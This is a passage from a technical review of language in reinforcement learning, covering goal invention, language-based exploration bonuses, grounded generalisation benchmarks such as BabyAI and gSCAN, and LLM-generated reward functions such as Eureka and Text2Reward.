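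At the end of each episode, a program acting as a parent describes what the agent has achieved. The agent turns "you grasp red cat" into the goal "grasp red cat" and adds it to a list of goals. It also trains a success classifier, treating the final state as a success for every description the program gave and as a failure for every other goal on the list. The classifier checks the objects one at a time and gives a reward if any of them fits the goal.

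The agent then makes up new goals by swapping words. If two known goals differ by only one word, it treats those two words as interchangeable. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in "grasp" and "grow", so the agent can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree", even if the partner never mentioned growing a tree. The method produced 136 goals that the partner never described. Of these, 56 were possible, and the rest included "grow red lamp" and "go bottom top".

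Colas and colleagues kept 64 of the 256 achievable goals out of the partner's descriptions, to test five kinds of generalisation:

| What was new | Example | Goals | Success before inventing goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour with an object | "Grasp red tree" | 4 | High |
| The name of an object | "Grasp red flower" | 8 | Poor |
| A verb with a category | "Grasp any animal" | 4 | High |
| A verb with an object | "Grasp any fly" | 4 | High |
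| A verb that works differently | "Grow any plant" | 44 | About half |

Agents that invented goals succeeded at 76% of attempts on these goals, compared with 51% for agents that didn't, averaged over ten runs each. Most of this gain must come from plants, which make up more than two thirds of the test. An agent that always managed the 12 goals in the "high" rows, grew plants half the time and never handled a flower would average 53%, close to the 51% for agents without invented goals.

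Before inventing goals, the agent brought plants food and water equally often, as it did with animals. Only water made plants grow, and the classifier, trained on examples of growing animals, could also recognise a growing plant. The agent was therefore rewarded only for bringing water, and gradually learned to bring more of it. The reward carried over to plants better than the behaviour did, which is the advantage that MacGlashan's group had claimed for rewards over action sequences. The benefit of inventing goals depended on the network's design. When the policy processed the whole scene at once instead of object by object, success was 15% with invented goals and 17% without.

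The invented goals also had to make sense. Goals made of random words did not significantly improve test performance, and adding more nonsensical goals to the normal list removed most of the benefit. Removing half of the invented goals did much less harm. The impossible goals still had some use because they led the agent to try more things, including bringing food and water to the furniture.

### Messages as goals and as novelty

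In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) added language to two strong exploration methods, AMIGo and NovelD. This let them avoid the weak baseline of LEARN's experiments.

AMIGo trains two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher chooses a location, and the student earns a reward for reaching it. The teacher earns 0.7 if the student needs at least a threshold number of steps, and loses 0.3 if the student gets there sooner or never arrives. The threshold rises as the student improves, so the teacher has to find goals that are difficult but possible.

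In the language version, L-AMIGo, the teacher instead chooses a message, such as "open the red door", from those the student has already triggered. Some layouts have no red door, so a second network estimates the probability that each goal is possible, and the program multiplies this estimate by the teacher's preference. Suppose the teacher prefers the red door to the blue one by 0.6 to 0.4, but the estimates are 0.1 for red and 0.9 for blue. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the teacher chooses the blue door 86% of the time.

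NovelD rewards an agent for moving from familiar states to unfamiliar ones:

r = max(N(now) − αN(one step earlier), 0)

The agent receives this bonus only on its first visit to a state in an episode. N is the state's novelty, which RND estimates by training one network to copy the outputs of another, random network. The copying error is the novelty estimate, since it is larger for states the agent has seldom seen. With α = 0.5, moving from a state with novelty 0.2 to one with novelty 0.9 gives a bonus of 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. L-NovelD keeps this bonus and adds a second one, calculated in the same way from the novelty of the game's messages.

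Mu and colleagues used 13 tasks with sparse rewards. In the six MiniGrid tasks, the agent has to fetch a ball from a locked room, usually after searching for a key. A successful attempt needs 6 to 12 of the 652 possible messages. The other seven tasks come from MiniHack. In one, the agent has to find a wand, pick it up, choose to zap something, select the wand and aim it at a minotaur. Agents that could do this had encountered about 60 messages, but needed only 5 to 10 of them. Many of the others were useless, such as "That is a silly thing to zap".

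The language versions beat the originals by 47% and 85%. These figures are relative increases in the task's own reward at the end of training, averaged over the middle half of the runs to limit the effect of outliers. They don't measure how much faster the agents learned. The scores behind them are:

| Method | MiniGrid | MiniHack | All tasks | All tasks, messages always in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
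| AMIGo | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| L-AMIGo | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| NovelD | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| L-NovelD | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The last column matters because the MiniGrid agents did not normally receive the messages in their observations, while the MiniHack agents did. When all the agents received them, the original methods improved and the language versions hardly changed. The language versions' gains over the original methods shrank to 23% and 46%, so an agent can get part of the benefit just from having the messages in its input.

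Language helped most in large environments. In the smallest version of one MiniGrid task, NovelD scored 0.88 and L-NovelD scored 0.90. In the largest version, NovelD scored 0.00 and L-NovelD scored 0.88. A bigger maze has many more states but hardly any new kinds of message.

Agents given a fixed reward for every message kept walking into the nearest wall to trigger the same message, and did worse than agents with no bonus. Rewarding only new messages wasn't enough either, because an agent also needs a reason to move through places where no message appears. Henaff and colleagues found something similar in MiniHack, where a bonus for new messages solved a task called Freeze but failed in a series of connected rooms, and a bonus for new positions did the reverse. Their own method did well on both without requiring a choice between messages and positions. It learned which features of an observation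 helped to predict the agent's actions and ignored the rest, which shows that an agent can ignore irrelevant details such as a clock without using language.

### Does it matter what the words mean?

Mu and colleagues replaced each message with a one-hot code, the arbitrary numbering that Chan's and Jiang's groups had used for instructions, and L-NovelD did about as well as before. They concluded that language helped mainly by grouping states together, and that the meanings of individual words mattered less.

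That fits L-NovelD better than L-AMIGo, whose score dropped by 0.20 to about 0.64. Plain AMIGo scored 0.57, so roughly three quarters of L-AMIGo's gain depended on the words. The difference makes sense because L-NovelD only has to detect new messages, while L-AMIGo's student has to carry out the goal, and words shared between goals help it reuse what it has learned.

Numbering the messages still leaves the groups intact, because every state with a red door gets the same number. Tam and colleagues broke up the groups themselves. Their agent explored a simulated house, the Playroom, where a program captioned each view ("You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed."). A network learned to predict the caption from the image, and the agent earned

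r = −log p(caption | image)

A caption with a probability of 0.01 gives a reward of 4.6, and one with a probability of 0.9 gives 0.1, so the reward shrinks as views become familiar.

For the control, the researchers grouped images by random visual features and assigned an existing caption to each group. The captions occurred about as often as before but no longer described the images. An agent with these captions learned to lift objects faster than one with ordinary RND, but failed at the harder tasks of putting an object somewhere and finding a toy. The agent with real captions did better. Fewer, larger groups therefore help with an easy task, but harder tasks need groups that correspond to real differences in the house.

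### Doing without a describer

Like HAL and ACTRCE, all these experiments relied on a program that could read the simulator's internal state and always told the truth.

Colas and colleagues relaxed part of this assumption. When the partner was present in only 10% of episodes, agents that invented goals did as well as agents that always had a partner but invented none. They did even better if the partner was present for the first 10% of episodes and then left. But the partner never gave a wrong description. Mu and colleagues used mostly irrelevant messages, which are a different problem from false ones.

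Tam and colleagues removed the describer by using pretrained vision-language models instead of the small, purpose-built language tools of earlier years. A model such as CLIP learns from captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. Two images that people would describe in the same way therefore tend to get similar vectors, even without captions. The agent received a reward when the vector for its current view differed from those it had stored earlier in the episode.

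In the Playroom, agents using images alone learned about as fast as agents with captions. The cost was clear in a simulated city, where the agent had no task except to explore. The researchers divided the city into 1,024 squares and counted how many the agent visited:

| What the agent used to judge novelty | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Visual features learned during training | 83 |
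| Image model trained to name objects | 111 |
| Vision-language models, images only | 153 and 162 |
| Vision-language models, with true captions | 225 and 241 |
| The agent's true position, by square | 539 |

Without captions, the agents covered about a third less ground and kept half of the gain over the visual features learned during training. The model trained to name objects helped much less than the models trained on captions, but it had also learned from far fewer pictures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. Even true captions leave out a lot, as the last row shows. "You are looking at a fire hydrant in a park" could describe many places in the city.

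People still supplied the descriptions, but in advance, by captioning the pictures the models trained on. Tam and colleagues expected the approach to work better in realistic scenes than in Atari games, which look little like those pictures. For simpler worlds, *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) trained a captioner on recordings of agents playing. The captioner was fairly accurate despite having little training data, even in situations unlike those in the recordings.

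A learned captioner has to be consistent as well as correct. If it described the static on the TV in ten different ways, all equally often, the robot would earn 50.2 over 100 steps instead of 18.6. L-AMIGo has a related weakness, because it treats "go to the door" and "approach the door" as separate goals. Comparing sentence vectors instead of exact words reduces the problem. *ExTra* (2026) does this when training language models, giving a bonus to answers whose vectors differ from those of earlier answers.

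Even a perfect description doesn't show which new things are worth finding. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) objected that an agent rewarded for novelty in words might keep rearranging furniture in every possible way, so they had a language model suggest more sensible goals. *ExTra* gives its bonus only to correct answers, so it works only where answers can be checked.

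## How much data did these methods need, and how far did they generalise?

Unlike Tam's vision-language models, earlier systems usually had only a few thousand sentences to learn from, and people wrote the rest of the connection between words and reward by hand. The table compares eight of them:

| System | Source of the language | Examples | Built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacGlashan (reward and punishment) | One researcher | 7 commands, with feedback on the robot's steps | List of tasks, object tests, model of the actions |
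| Arumugam | Mechanical Turk | 3,047 commands labelled with a level and a reward | List of rewards, levels, subgoals |
| Williams | Mechanical Turk | 2,037 commands with before-and-after states | Starting dictionary, object tests |
| Gopalan (temporal logic) | Mechanical Turk | 857 commands with formulas, expanded to 3,382 | Symbols for rooms and objects |
| LEARN | Mechanical Turk | 6,870 descriptions of 2,708 clips | A success reward for each task |
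| AGILE | Formal notation | Up to 130,000 goal states | Notation that determined the network's structure |
| Fu | Templates | 1,004 tasks with ten demonstrations each | Labelled images, maps for training |
| LOReL (real robot) | Mechanical Turk | About 1,600 described recordings | Rules for creating examples of failure |

Much of this data taught the systems different ways to phrase a small number of tasks. Williams's commands covered 23 tasks, with an average of about 89 commands per task, and Arumugam's covered only ten tasks.

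The table shows how much data each group used, which may be more or less than it needed. A few studies directly measured how much data was needed, mostly for agents that learned to follow commands rather than for reward models.

### How many demonstrations does a simple command take?

Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built BabyAI, the grid world that ELLA later used, to find out how far researchers were from letting a person teach an agent language. It has 19 levels of increasing difficulty. A small grammar generates about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ different commands, from "go to the red ball" to "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". A hand-written program checks whether the agent has carried out a command, and another, called the bot, demonstrates how to do it.

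The agent sees a 7-by-7 area in front of it. The researchers counted how many demonstrations it had to imitate, or how many episodes of reinforcement learning it needed, to succeed 99% of the time:

| Task | Demonstrations | Episodes with reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball among grey boxes | 8,400–12,400 | 15,900–17,400 |
| Go to the red ball among varied objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
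| Go to the named object | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1,114,000 |
| Pick up an object, which may be described by its location | 204,000–241,000 | 1,447,000–1,643,000 |
| Put one object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2,186,000–2,727,000 |
| Go to the named object in a maze of nine rooms | 341,000–409,000 | 816,000–1,964,000 |

The third row differs from the second mainly in that the agent has to read the command to know which object to approach, and this roughly tripled the number of demonstrations needed. At ten seconds per demonstration, a person would need more than 400 hours to teach the agent to go to a named object in a single room, a task that takes about five steps. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated that data efficiency would have to improve at least a thousandfold before real people could do the teaching.

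Choosing the lessons well helped, though not nearly that much. When the bot gave new demonstrations only for missions the agent had failed, the agent needed about 1,800 demonstrations to learn the easiest task in the table and about 100,000 to learn to go to a named object. Agents that had first learned to go to named objects needed only 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn to pick them up. But agents that first practised in a maze with only one object, where they could ignore the command, took longer to learn the nine-room task.

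Even a million demonstrations were not enough for the hardest level, which combines all the skills. The agent succeeded there 77% of the time.

### Known words in new combinations

An agent that has learned "red" and "square" separately should not need examples of "red square". *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (Ruis, Andreas and colleagues, 2020) tests this with gSCAN, another grid world with template commands. A network receives a command and a complete view of the grid, and must produce the correct actions in order. It learns from more than 300,000 correct examples, without any reward.

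The researchers removed particular combinations from the training data and used them as tests. An answer counted only if every action was correct. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, repeated the tests with a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models:

| What was missing from training | Recurrent network, 2020 | Transformer, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
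| Nothing (new layouts only) | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| Calling a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5% | 99.3% |
| Calling a medium-small circle "small" | 35.0% | 99.0% |
| Pushing a certain heavy square | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0% | 0% |
| "Cautiously" (one example only) | 0% | 0% |
| "Pull" with "while spinning" | 22.7% | 22.2% |

The recurrent network had seen red squares in the background and followed many commands about red circles and blue squares. Yet when told to go to "the red square", it succeeded 8% of the time, worse than picking an object at random. Creating new training examples by swapping similar phrases raised the overall score on red squares to 79% but lowered the score on ordinary commands to 88%.

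The Transformer solved the problems that required identifying objects but not those that required new sequences of actions. When the target was to the south-west, it often reached the right row or column and then stopped. After one example of "cautiously", which means looking both ways before each step, it reached the right place 98% of the time but never moved correctly. The recurrent network's score had risen only to 4.6% after fifty examples.

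These failures would affect a reward system in different ways. If a reward model can't recognise a red square, the robot pursues the wrong goal. Given the right target, a planner can work out how to go south-west without having seen an example. "Cautiously" is harder, because the reward would have to cover the route as well as the target.

The Transformer also needed a lot of data to succeed. Qiu and colleagues found that most scores fell sharply with fewer than about 144,000 examples, 40% of the full 360,000. When they shrank the language by removing a noun, a colour and an adverb, about 110,000 examples were left, and the network needed more than 80% of them. It had evidently not learned a general rule for combining words from a few examples.

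They also wrote new commands such as "a blue square north of a red circle". The Transformer scored 49.5% on targets south-west of the second object, a relation missing from training. A simpler version, without the connections that let it process words and images together, scored 87.1% on these targets but did much worse on other tests.

### Does a richer environment help?

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, argued that some failures to generalise come from the artificial worlds in which researchers train networks. They used reinforcement learning to teach an agent to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. Then they told it to put the other seven there. Averages over five agents were:

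| Environment | Success with the other seven objects |
|---|---|
| Grid seen from above | 40% |
| Grid with the view centred on the agent | 60% |
| Simulated 3D room seen through the agent's eyes | 63% |

Centring the view on the agent therefore accounted for most of the difference. The agent then always appears in the same place, so approaching an object on the left looks much the same anywhere in the room.

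Moving around also helped agents generalise. A network that had to identify an object of a new colour and shape from a single image was right 80% of the time, while an agent that could walk towards the objects was always right. The agent saw each object from many distances and angles, which gave it more varied training data.

Training on more words also improved generalisation. Hill and colleagues trained an agent to obey commands like "find a not box" in a room with two objects, then tested it on "not" with other nouns. After training on six nouns, it was right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With 40 nouns it reached 60%, and with 100 it reached 78%.

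However, poor environments can't fully explain the gSCAN results. The Transformer raised the score on red squares from 23.5% to 99.3% in the same flat grid with the same training data, so the choice of network mattered a lot. The 3D experiments also didn't test adverbs or new directions. Their main test, applying a known verb to another known object, resembles gSCAN's heavy-square pushing test, where even the recurrent network did well.

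### From templates to people's own words

An agent can generalise perfectly within a template language and still fail when a person types a command. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) measured this gap in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*. Their agent learned from templates such as "Put a train on the bed", with a programmed reward for success. People then described the same tasks in their own words, writing commands such as "Place a toyvehicle on the bed" and "place the rail on tthe bed". They used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

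Some agents encoded the commands with BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text. The researchers left BERT's weights unchanged so that the agent would not overfit to the templates. They also trained some agents on commands with artificial typing errors, replacing 1% of the letters with those on neighbouring keys.

| Text encoder | Templates | Synonyms for both nouns | People's commands |
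|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words, no pretraining | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Word pieces, no pretraining, typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT, averaged word vectors | 99% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an added attention layer | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| The same, with typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |
| Placing an object at random | 17% | 17% | 17% |

BERT helped greatly with synonyms because it had already learned from text that a locomotive is a kind of train. On commands written by people, spelling was a large part of the problem. An agent trained with typing errors but no pretraining beat every BERT agent trained without typing errors. The best agent needed both pretraining and practice with typing errors.

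Five people who played the same game succeeded 69% of the time. Some commands were too ambiguous to understand, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when every object could be a toy. The agent's 70% suggests that it understood most of the commands that could be understood. But it only had to choose among ten objects and two places to put them. BERT let it recognise new words for familiar tasks but did not teach it new tasks.

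### Labelling a small part of the data

Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, reduced the need for descriptions by using recordings without them. People steered a simulated robot arm for about seven hours, opening drawers and moving a block however they liked. A program cut the recording into about 10 million clips of one to two seconds, and workers described 10,000 of them by answering "How do I go from start to finish?"

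The other clips trained the same policy, with each clip's last image as the goal. One encoder converts goal images into vectors, another converts sentences, and the policy accepts either kind of vector. It can therefore learn how to open a drawer mostly from images, and needs sentences mainly to learn how people describe that task.

The policy completed 68.6% of single commands across 18 kinds of task, compared with 66.4% for a policy that needed an image of the goal. A policy trained on 100 described demonstrations of each task completed 20.0%. When the free play was cut to the same total length as those demonstrations, success was 47.1%, so the variety of the recordings helped as well as their quantity.

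Only 0.1% of the clips had descriptions, but describing them took more work than this percentage suggests, because the program starts new clips at every frame and they overlap heavily. Played one after another, the 10,000 described clips would last about three to six hours, almost as long as the original recording. About three quarters of the commands in the test appeared word for word in the training data.

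A pretrained sentence encoder raised success to 74.1% overall, and from 37.6% to 60.2% on commands reworded with unfamiliar synonyms. Lynch and Sermanet used imitation without a reward, so their robot could not improve by practising. Nair's group used similar descriptions, written after the fact, to train LOReL's reward.

### Descriptions that help in a new game

All these agents had to learn what to do from commands. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Narasimhan, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2017) instead used descriptions of how a game works, which can remain useful when the goal changes.

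The researchers collected about 36 sentences per game and linked each to the figure it described. The agent represents each figure with two vectors, one for its identity and one for its description. A planning network uses both to estimate rewards and future values across the grid. In a new game, the identity vectors of unfamiliar figures start random, but the agent can already use their descriptions.

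They trained agents on one group of games and then let them learn another. The table compares agents that had the same planning network, with and without text:

| New game | Early reward, no text | Early reward, text | Final reward, no text | Final reward, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster version of *Friends & Enemies* | 0.12 | 0.70 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| *Freeway* | −0.32 | −0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
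| *Boulderchase* | 3.77 | 5.37 | 12.22 | 12.08 |

The text helped the agents early in training but made almost no difference by the end, when they had learned the same things by playing. Fewer than a fifth of the words in the text for *Freeway* and *Boulderchase* also appeared in the text for the training games.

Text did not always help an agent without the planning network. In *Boulderchase*, adding descriptions to an ordinary deep Q-learner lowered its early reward from 3.77 to 3.44. Narasimhan and colleagues warned that misleading descriptions could cause failures. Although 36 sentences is very little text, somebody had to match each one to the right figure in every new game.

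### What happened to the benchmarks

Researchers later designed methods for the parts of gSCAN that the Transformer had failed. *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation* (Ruis and Lake, 2022) divides the network into modules and adds training data to handle adverbs. *Recursive Decoding* (2022) focuses on new directions and longer action sequences. In robotics, *What Matters in Language Conditioned Robotic Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2022) improves several parts of Lynch and Sermanet's approach and substantially beats the best earlier results on CALVIN, a benchmark of long tasks.

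*BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made three small changes to the original BabyAI network. These cut the number of episodes needed for reinforcement learning by up to two thirds, and raised the success rate on the hardest level after imitation learning from 77% to 90.4%.

Language models now do well on a version of BabyAI, but their scores don't measure the same ability as the 2018 agent's. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters scored 96.67% after reinforcement learning, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 94.44% and GPT-4o at 86.67%. According to *PriorZero* (2026), the AgentGym version describes the grid in words, offers high-level actions and gives a shaped reward. The 2018 agent had to learn English, perception and single-step actions from a reward given only for completing the task.

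Some of the original missions may also have been impossible. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) leaves out three of the 19 levels because they can place the only key to a locked door behind that door. The 2018 agent scored 87.2% on one of these levels, where it had to work out that it must unlock a door. If the original program also placed keys this way, some of the agent's failures on that level were on missions it could not have completed.

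## What did large language models replace, and what did they leave in place?

BERT helped Hill's agent understand new words for familiar tasks, but people still programmed the reward. From about 2022, larger models also took over translating commands into rewards, judging whether behaviour matched a description, and suggesting what an agent should explore. They needed far fewer paired examples than the older systems, or none, but people still had to give them access to the state of the world and check the rewards they produced.

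### Filling in the blanks of a reward

MacGlashan's robots built rewards from tests that a programmer had written, such as whether a toy is in a room. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, also wrote the building blocks by hand, but let OpenAI's GPT-4 choose among them. They worked with two simulated robots, one with four legs and one with an arm and a five-fingered hand. Each building block measures how far a quantity x is from a target ψ, and the reward adds them up with weights w:

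R = −Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − ψᵢ)²

GPT-4 first fills in a template describing the motion, including details such as torso height, then turns the description into function calls that set the targets. The prompt gives the torso height as about 0.3 metres when the robot is on four feet and 0.65 metres when it stands upright. If GPT-4 sets the target to 0.65 for "stand upright on two back feet", with a weight of 1, a robot on all fours gets a reward of −0.1225 from this term, and one with its torso at 0.6 metres gets −0.0025. MacGlashan's true-or-false tests gave no partial reward for getting closer to the target.

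A planner then searches for movements that maximise the reward. It uses a simulation of the robot and replans at every control step, so the robot can respond without training.

GPT-4 needed only the template, a list of functions and a sample answer that showed the format, rather than a set of commands paired with rewards. It also interpreted "It's early in the morning, make the robot head towards the sun" as an instruction to face east. An older translation model would have needed examples to do the same. But the reward vocabulary was still small. For the arm, it consisted of nine names, including "apple" and "drawer_handle", and functions for distance, rotation, height, and how far a drawer or tap was open.

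The evaluation covered 17 tasks, with ten generated rewards per task and 50 runs per reward. The system reliably handled 90% of the tasks, compared with 50% for a system in which GPT-4 called ready-made movement skills. Without the template, the reward for opening a drawer often left out moving the hand to the handle.

Yu and colleagues did not test an older translator on these tasks. The closest comparison comes from translation into temporal logic, where Lang2LTL did worse on the Cleanup World commands than a small network trained on them.

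### Writing the whole reward

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to write the reward as Python code. An expert first describes the environment as a set of Python classes, with comments explaining the variables, and lists useful functions. Running the generated code and sending any error messages back to GPT-4 reduced the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.

Free-form code can handle objects that Yu's building blocks could not, such as an office chair, whose surface is too complicated to represent as a single position. On one of their two manipulation benchmarks, Xie and colleagues could apply an adapted version of Yu's method to only two tasks. On 13 of the 17 tasks across both benchmarks, policies trained on the generated code did about as well as or better than those trained on experts' rewards.

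The system can also revise its code using comments from a person who has watched the robot. On a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to nearly 100%, but only when the first version of the code was fairly good. The researchers wrote these comments themselves, using only the videos and learning curves that an ordinary user would see.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the expert's description with the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. However, people have to supply a fitness function, a program that scores the trained policy, for instance by how fast the robot runs.

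For each task, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions. The program trains a policy on each and scores the policies with the fitness function. It then gives GPT-4 the best reward function and a record of how each part of that reward changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. Each search has five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, so they trained up to 400 policies for each task.

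One reward for turning an object in a robot hand had the form

0.5 × (closeness to the right orientation) + 0.3 × (closeness of the fingertips) − 0.2 × (penalty for spinning too fast)

If the record shows that one part of the reward hardly changed during training, GPT-4 can rescale or rewrite that part. When GPT-4 received only the fitness scores, without this record, the average result fell by 28.6% on one of the two sets of tasks.

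Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on 24 of 29 tasks. The abstract says that Eureka outperformed the experts on 83% of tasks, but this is the same fraction, so it seems to include ties. Eureka had an advantage because it chose among hundreds of candidates using the same fitness function that determined the final scores. But the researchers also kept learning algorithm settings that suited the experts' rewards.

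The table compares what people supplied in these systems and in two of the older ones:

| System | What a reward could refer to | Examples linking words to rewards | How the system or its users checked the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacGlashan | True-or-false tests on objects | Commands with demonstrations or feedback | Against the demonstration or feedback |
| Williams | Tests, relations and comparisons | 2,037 commands with before-and-after states | Against those states |
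| Yu | Hand-written terms for positions and distances | A sample answer | By watching the robot |
| Xie | Python classes and functions | None, or one similar task with its code | By watching videos |
| Ma | Variables in the simulator's code | None | With a fitness function |

Unlike the older robots, Eureka has to train a policy before it can check a reward. Each search took less than a day on eight high-end graphics processors, in a simulator that can speed up training by up to a thousand times, which a physical robot couldn't match. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that Eureka must be given a measure of good performance.

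### How reliable is generated reward code?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested generated rewards in MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that Mu's group had used. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, wrote a reward function for each task. In a second version, the program trained an agent briefly, looked for warning signs such as high reward with little success, and asked for a revision up to three times. These are the average success rates over ten runs:

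| Task | No extra reward | First attempt | With revision | Hand-written reward | Novelty bonus (RND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and open a door | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| Find a key in a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% | 10.4% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% | 52.3% |
| Reach a goal in four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% | 6.1% |

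Generated rewards helped greatly where the agent had to find a key first, but hurt performance on the last two tasks. One of the harmful rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent had also gone in circles. The language model could write any bonus, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping didn't apply.

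The first attempts at a reward varied a lot in quality. When the researchers trained five agents on each of five generated rewards for the key-and-door task, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success, so retraining with a bad reward wouldn't have helped much.

Stronger models with better instructions were more reliable. Given a full description of the interface and a list of common mistakes, Claude Opus 5 averaged 91.1% on the key-and-door task and 84.2% in the corridor on the first attempt. Both averages rose to 99.9% after revision, but ten runs were too few to establish that the revisions caused the improvement.

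The generated code still relied on information from the simulator, including the agent's position, the object it was carrying, and short descriptions of events. In five runs of the corridor task, removing the event descriptions raised success from 55.2% to 86.8%, though results varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions could lead the model to write overly specific rewards. They did not test ELLA or other older language-based rewards on these tasks.

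### Better searches and changing wishes

Eureka passes only its best reward to the next round. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *RF-Agent*, which keeps every attempt in a tree so that it can return to an earlier idea or combine parts of several. They gave both methods 80 attempts per task and scored the results on a scale where 0 is training on the fitness function alone and 1 is training on the expert's reward.

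The average over seven tasks depends heavily on one of them, opening a cabinet. The expert's reward hardly helped there, so even a small improvement produced a huge score. The last column recalculates the average without it, using the published results:

| Method and language model | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
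| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

The better search helped the weaker model most. With GPT-4o, the difference between the methods is fairly small without the cabinet. Gao and colleagues note that their method still needs as much repeated training as before.

Some newer methods try to avoid repeated training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which uses recorded behaviour to revise reward code without training a new policy each time. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), the language model changes the robot's controller after a single trial. This second method is much faster than Eureka but performs worse on tasks that benefit from extensive practice.

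All these searches keep the goal fixed, but people often change their minds once they see a robot move. For *ROSETTA*, Srivastava, Wang and colleagues collected 116 comments from people watching a simulated arm, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." One language model works out what each comment refers to and divides the new task into stages, and another writes the reward code. People were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of the comments.

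ROSETTA did better than Eureka and Text2Reward when a comment changed the task, and about as well when the comment only corrected a mistake. Each system got one attempt per comment, which put Eureka and Text2Reward at a disadvantage because they were designed to improve a reward over several rounds.

ROSETTA's policies had an average success rate of 87%, but the generated code also defined success, so even a high rate can't replace asking people whether the robot did what they wanted. If the language model largely ignored an oddly worded comment, the robot could score well by repeating the old task. A robot could also fail by the code's measure and still be preferred. One person asked the robot to push a ball on the table next to a bin, then chose a video in which it pushed the ball gently but never reached the target set by the code. The policies that did reach the target had picked the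 ball up.

### From small matching networks to pretrained video models

LEARN and PixL2R used at most a few thousand descriptions to learn whether behaviour matched a sentence. MineCLIP, a 2022 reward model for the game Minecraft, learned from a large collection of online videos and their transcripts. In 2023, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues used CLIP without further training or any task data. Their reward was the similarity between an image of a simulated humanoid and a sentence describing what it should do, such as kneel.

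Alakuijala and colleagues objected that such rewards use only the current image, or a short stretch of recent images in MineCLIP's case. A picture of a half-open drawer doesn't show whether it is opening or closing. Their Video-Language Critic starts from CLIP but combines 12 images from the whole attempt with the sentence, and a network trained for this purpose outputs the score S. It learns to give matching videos and sentences higher scores than mismatched ones, and pays a penalty whenever the score falls during a successful video:

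penalty = Σ max(Sₜ − Sₜ₊₁, 0)

For scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the penalty is 0.1, because the score falls only once, from 0.5 to 0.4. PixL2R's targets also rose over time, but at a fixed rate.

The pretrained model still needed examples of the tasks to work well. Alakuijala and colleagues trained one version on 2,000 successful and 1,600 failed attempts at 50 simulated tasks. This was 72 videos per task, compared with 100 for PixL2R. Another version used 698,000 recordings of real robots, with none from the simulator. They tested both on 25 of the tasks:

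| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| True success signal only | 58% |
| With the critic trained on other robots | 63% |
| With the critic trained on these tasks | 78% |

They measured success at the point in training where agents using an expert's hand-written reward solved each task at least 98% of the time. The learned critic saved people the work of writing that reward, but agents trained with the critic didn't perform as well. The agents also received the simulator's exact state as input, and a true signal when they finished the task.

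Pretraining alone can't explain why the critic outperformed LOReL's older classifier on unfamiliar tasks. Voltron and R3M, two other pretrained models adapted to the same videos, led to average success rates of 29% and 16%, below the 41% reached with the true signal alone. The general-purpose models that Liang's group tested in 2026 didn't need this adaptation, but they were not yet reliable enough for reward shaping.

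### Suggesting goals and judging events

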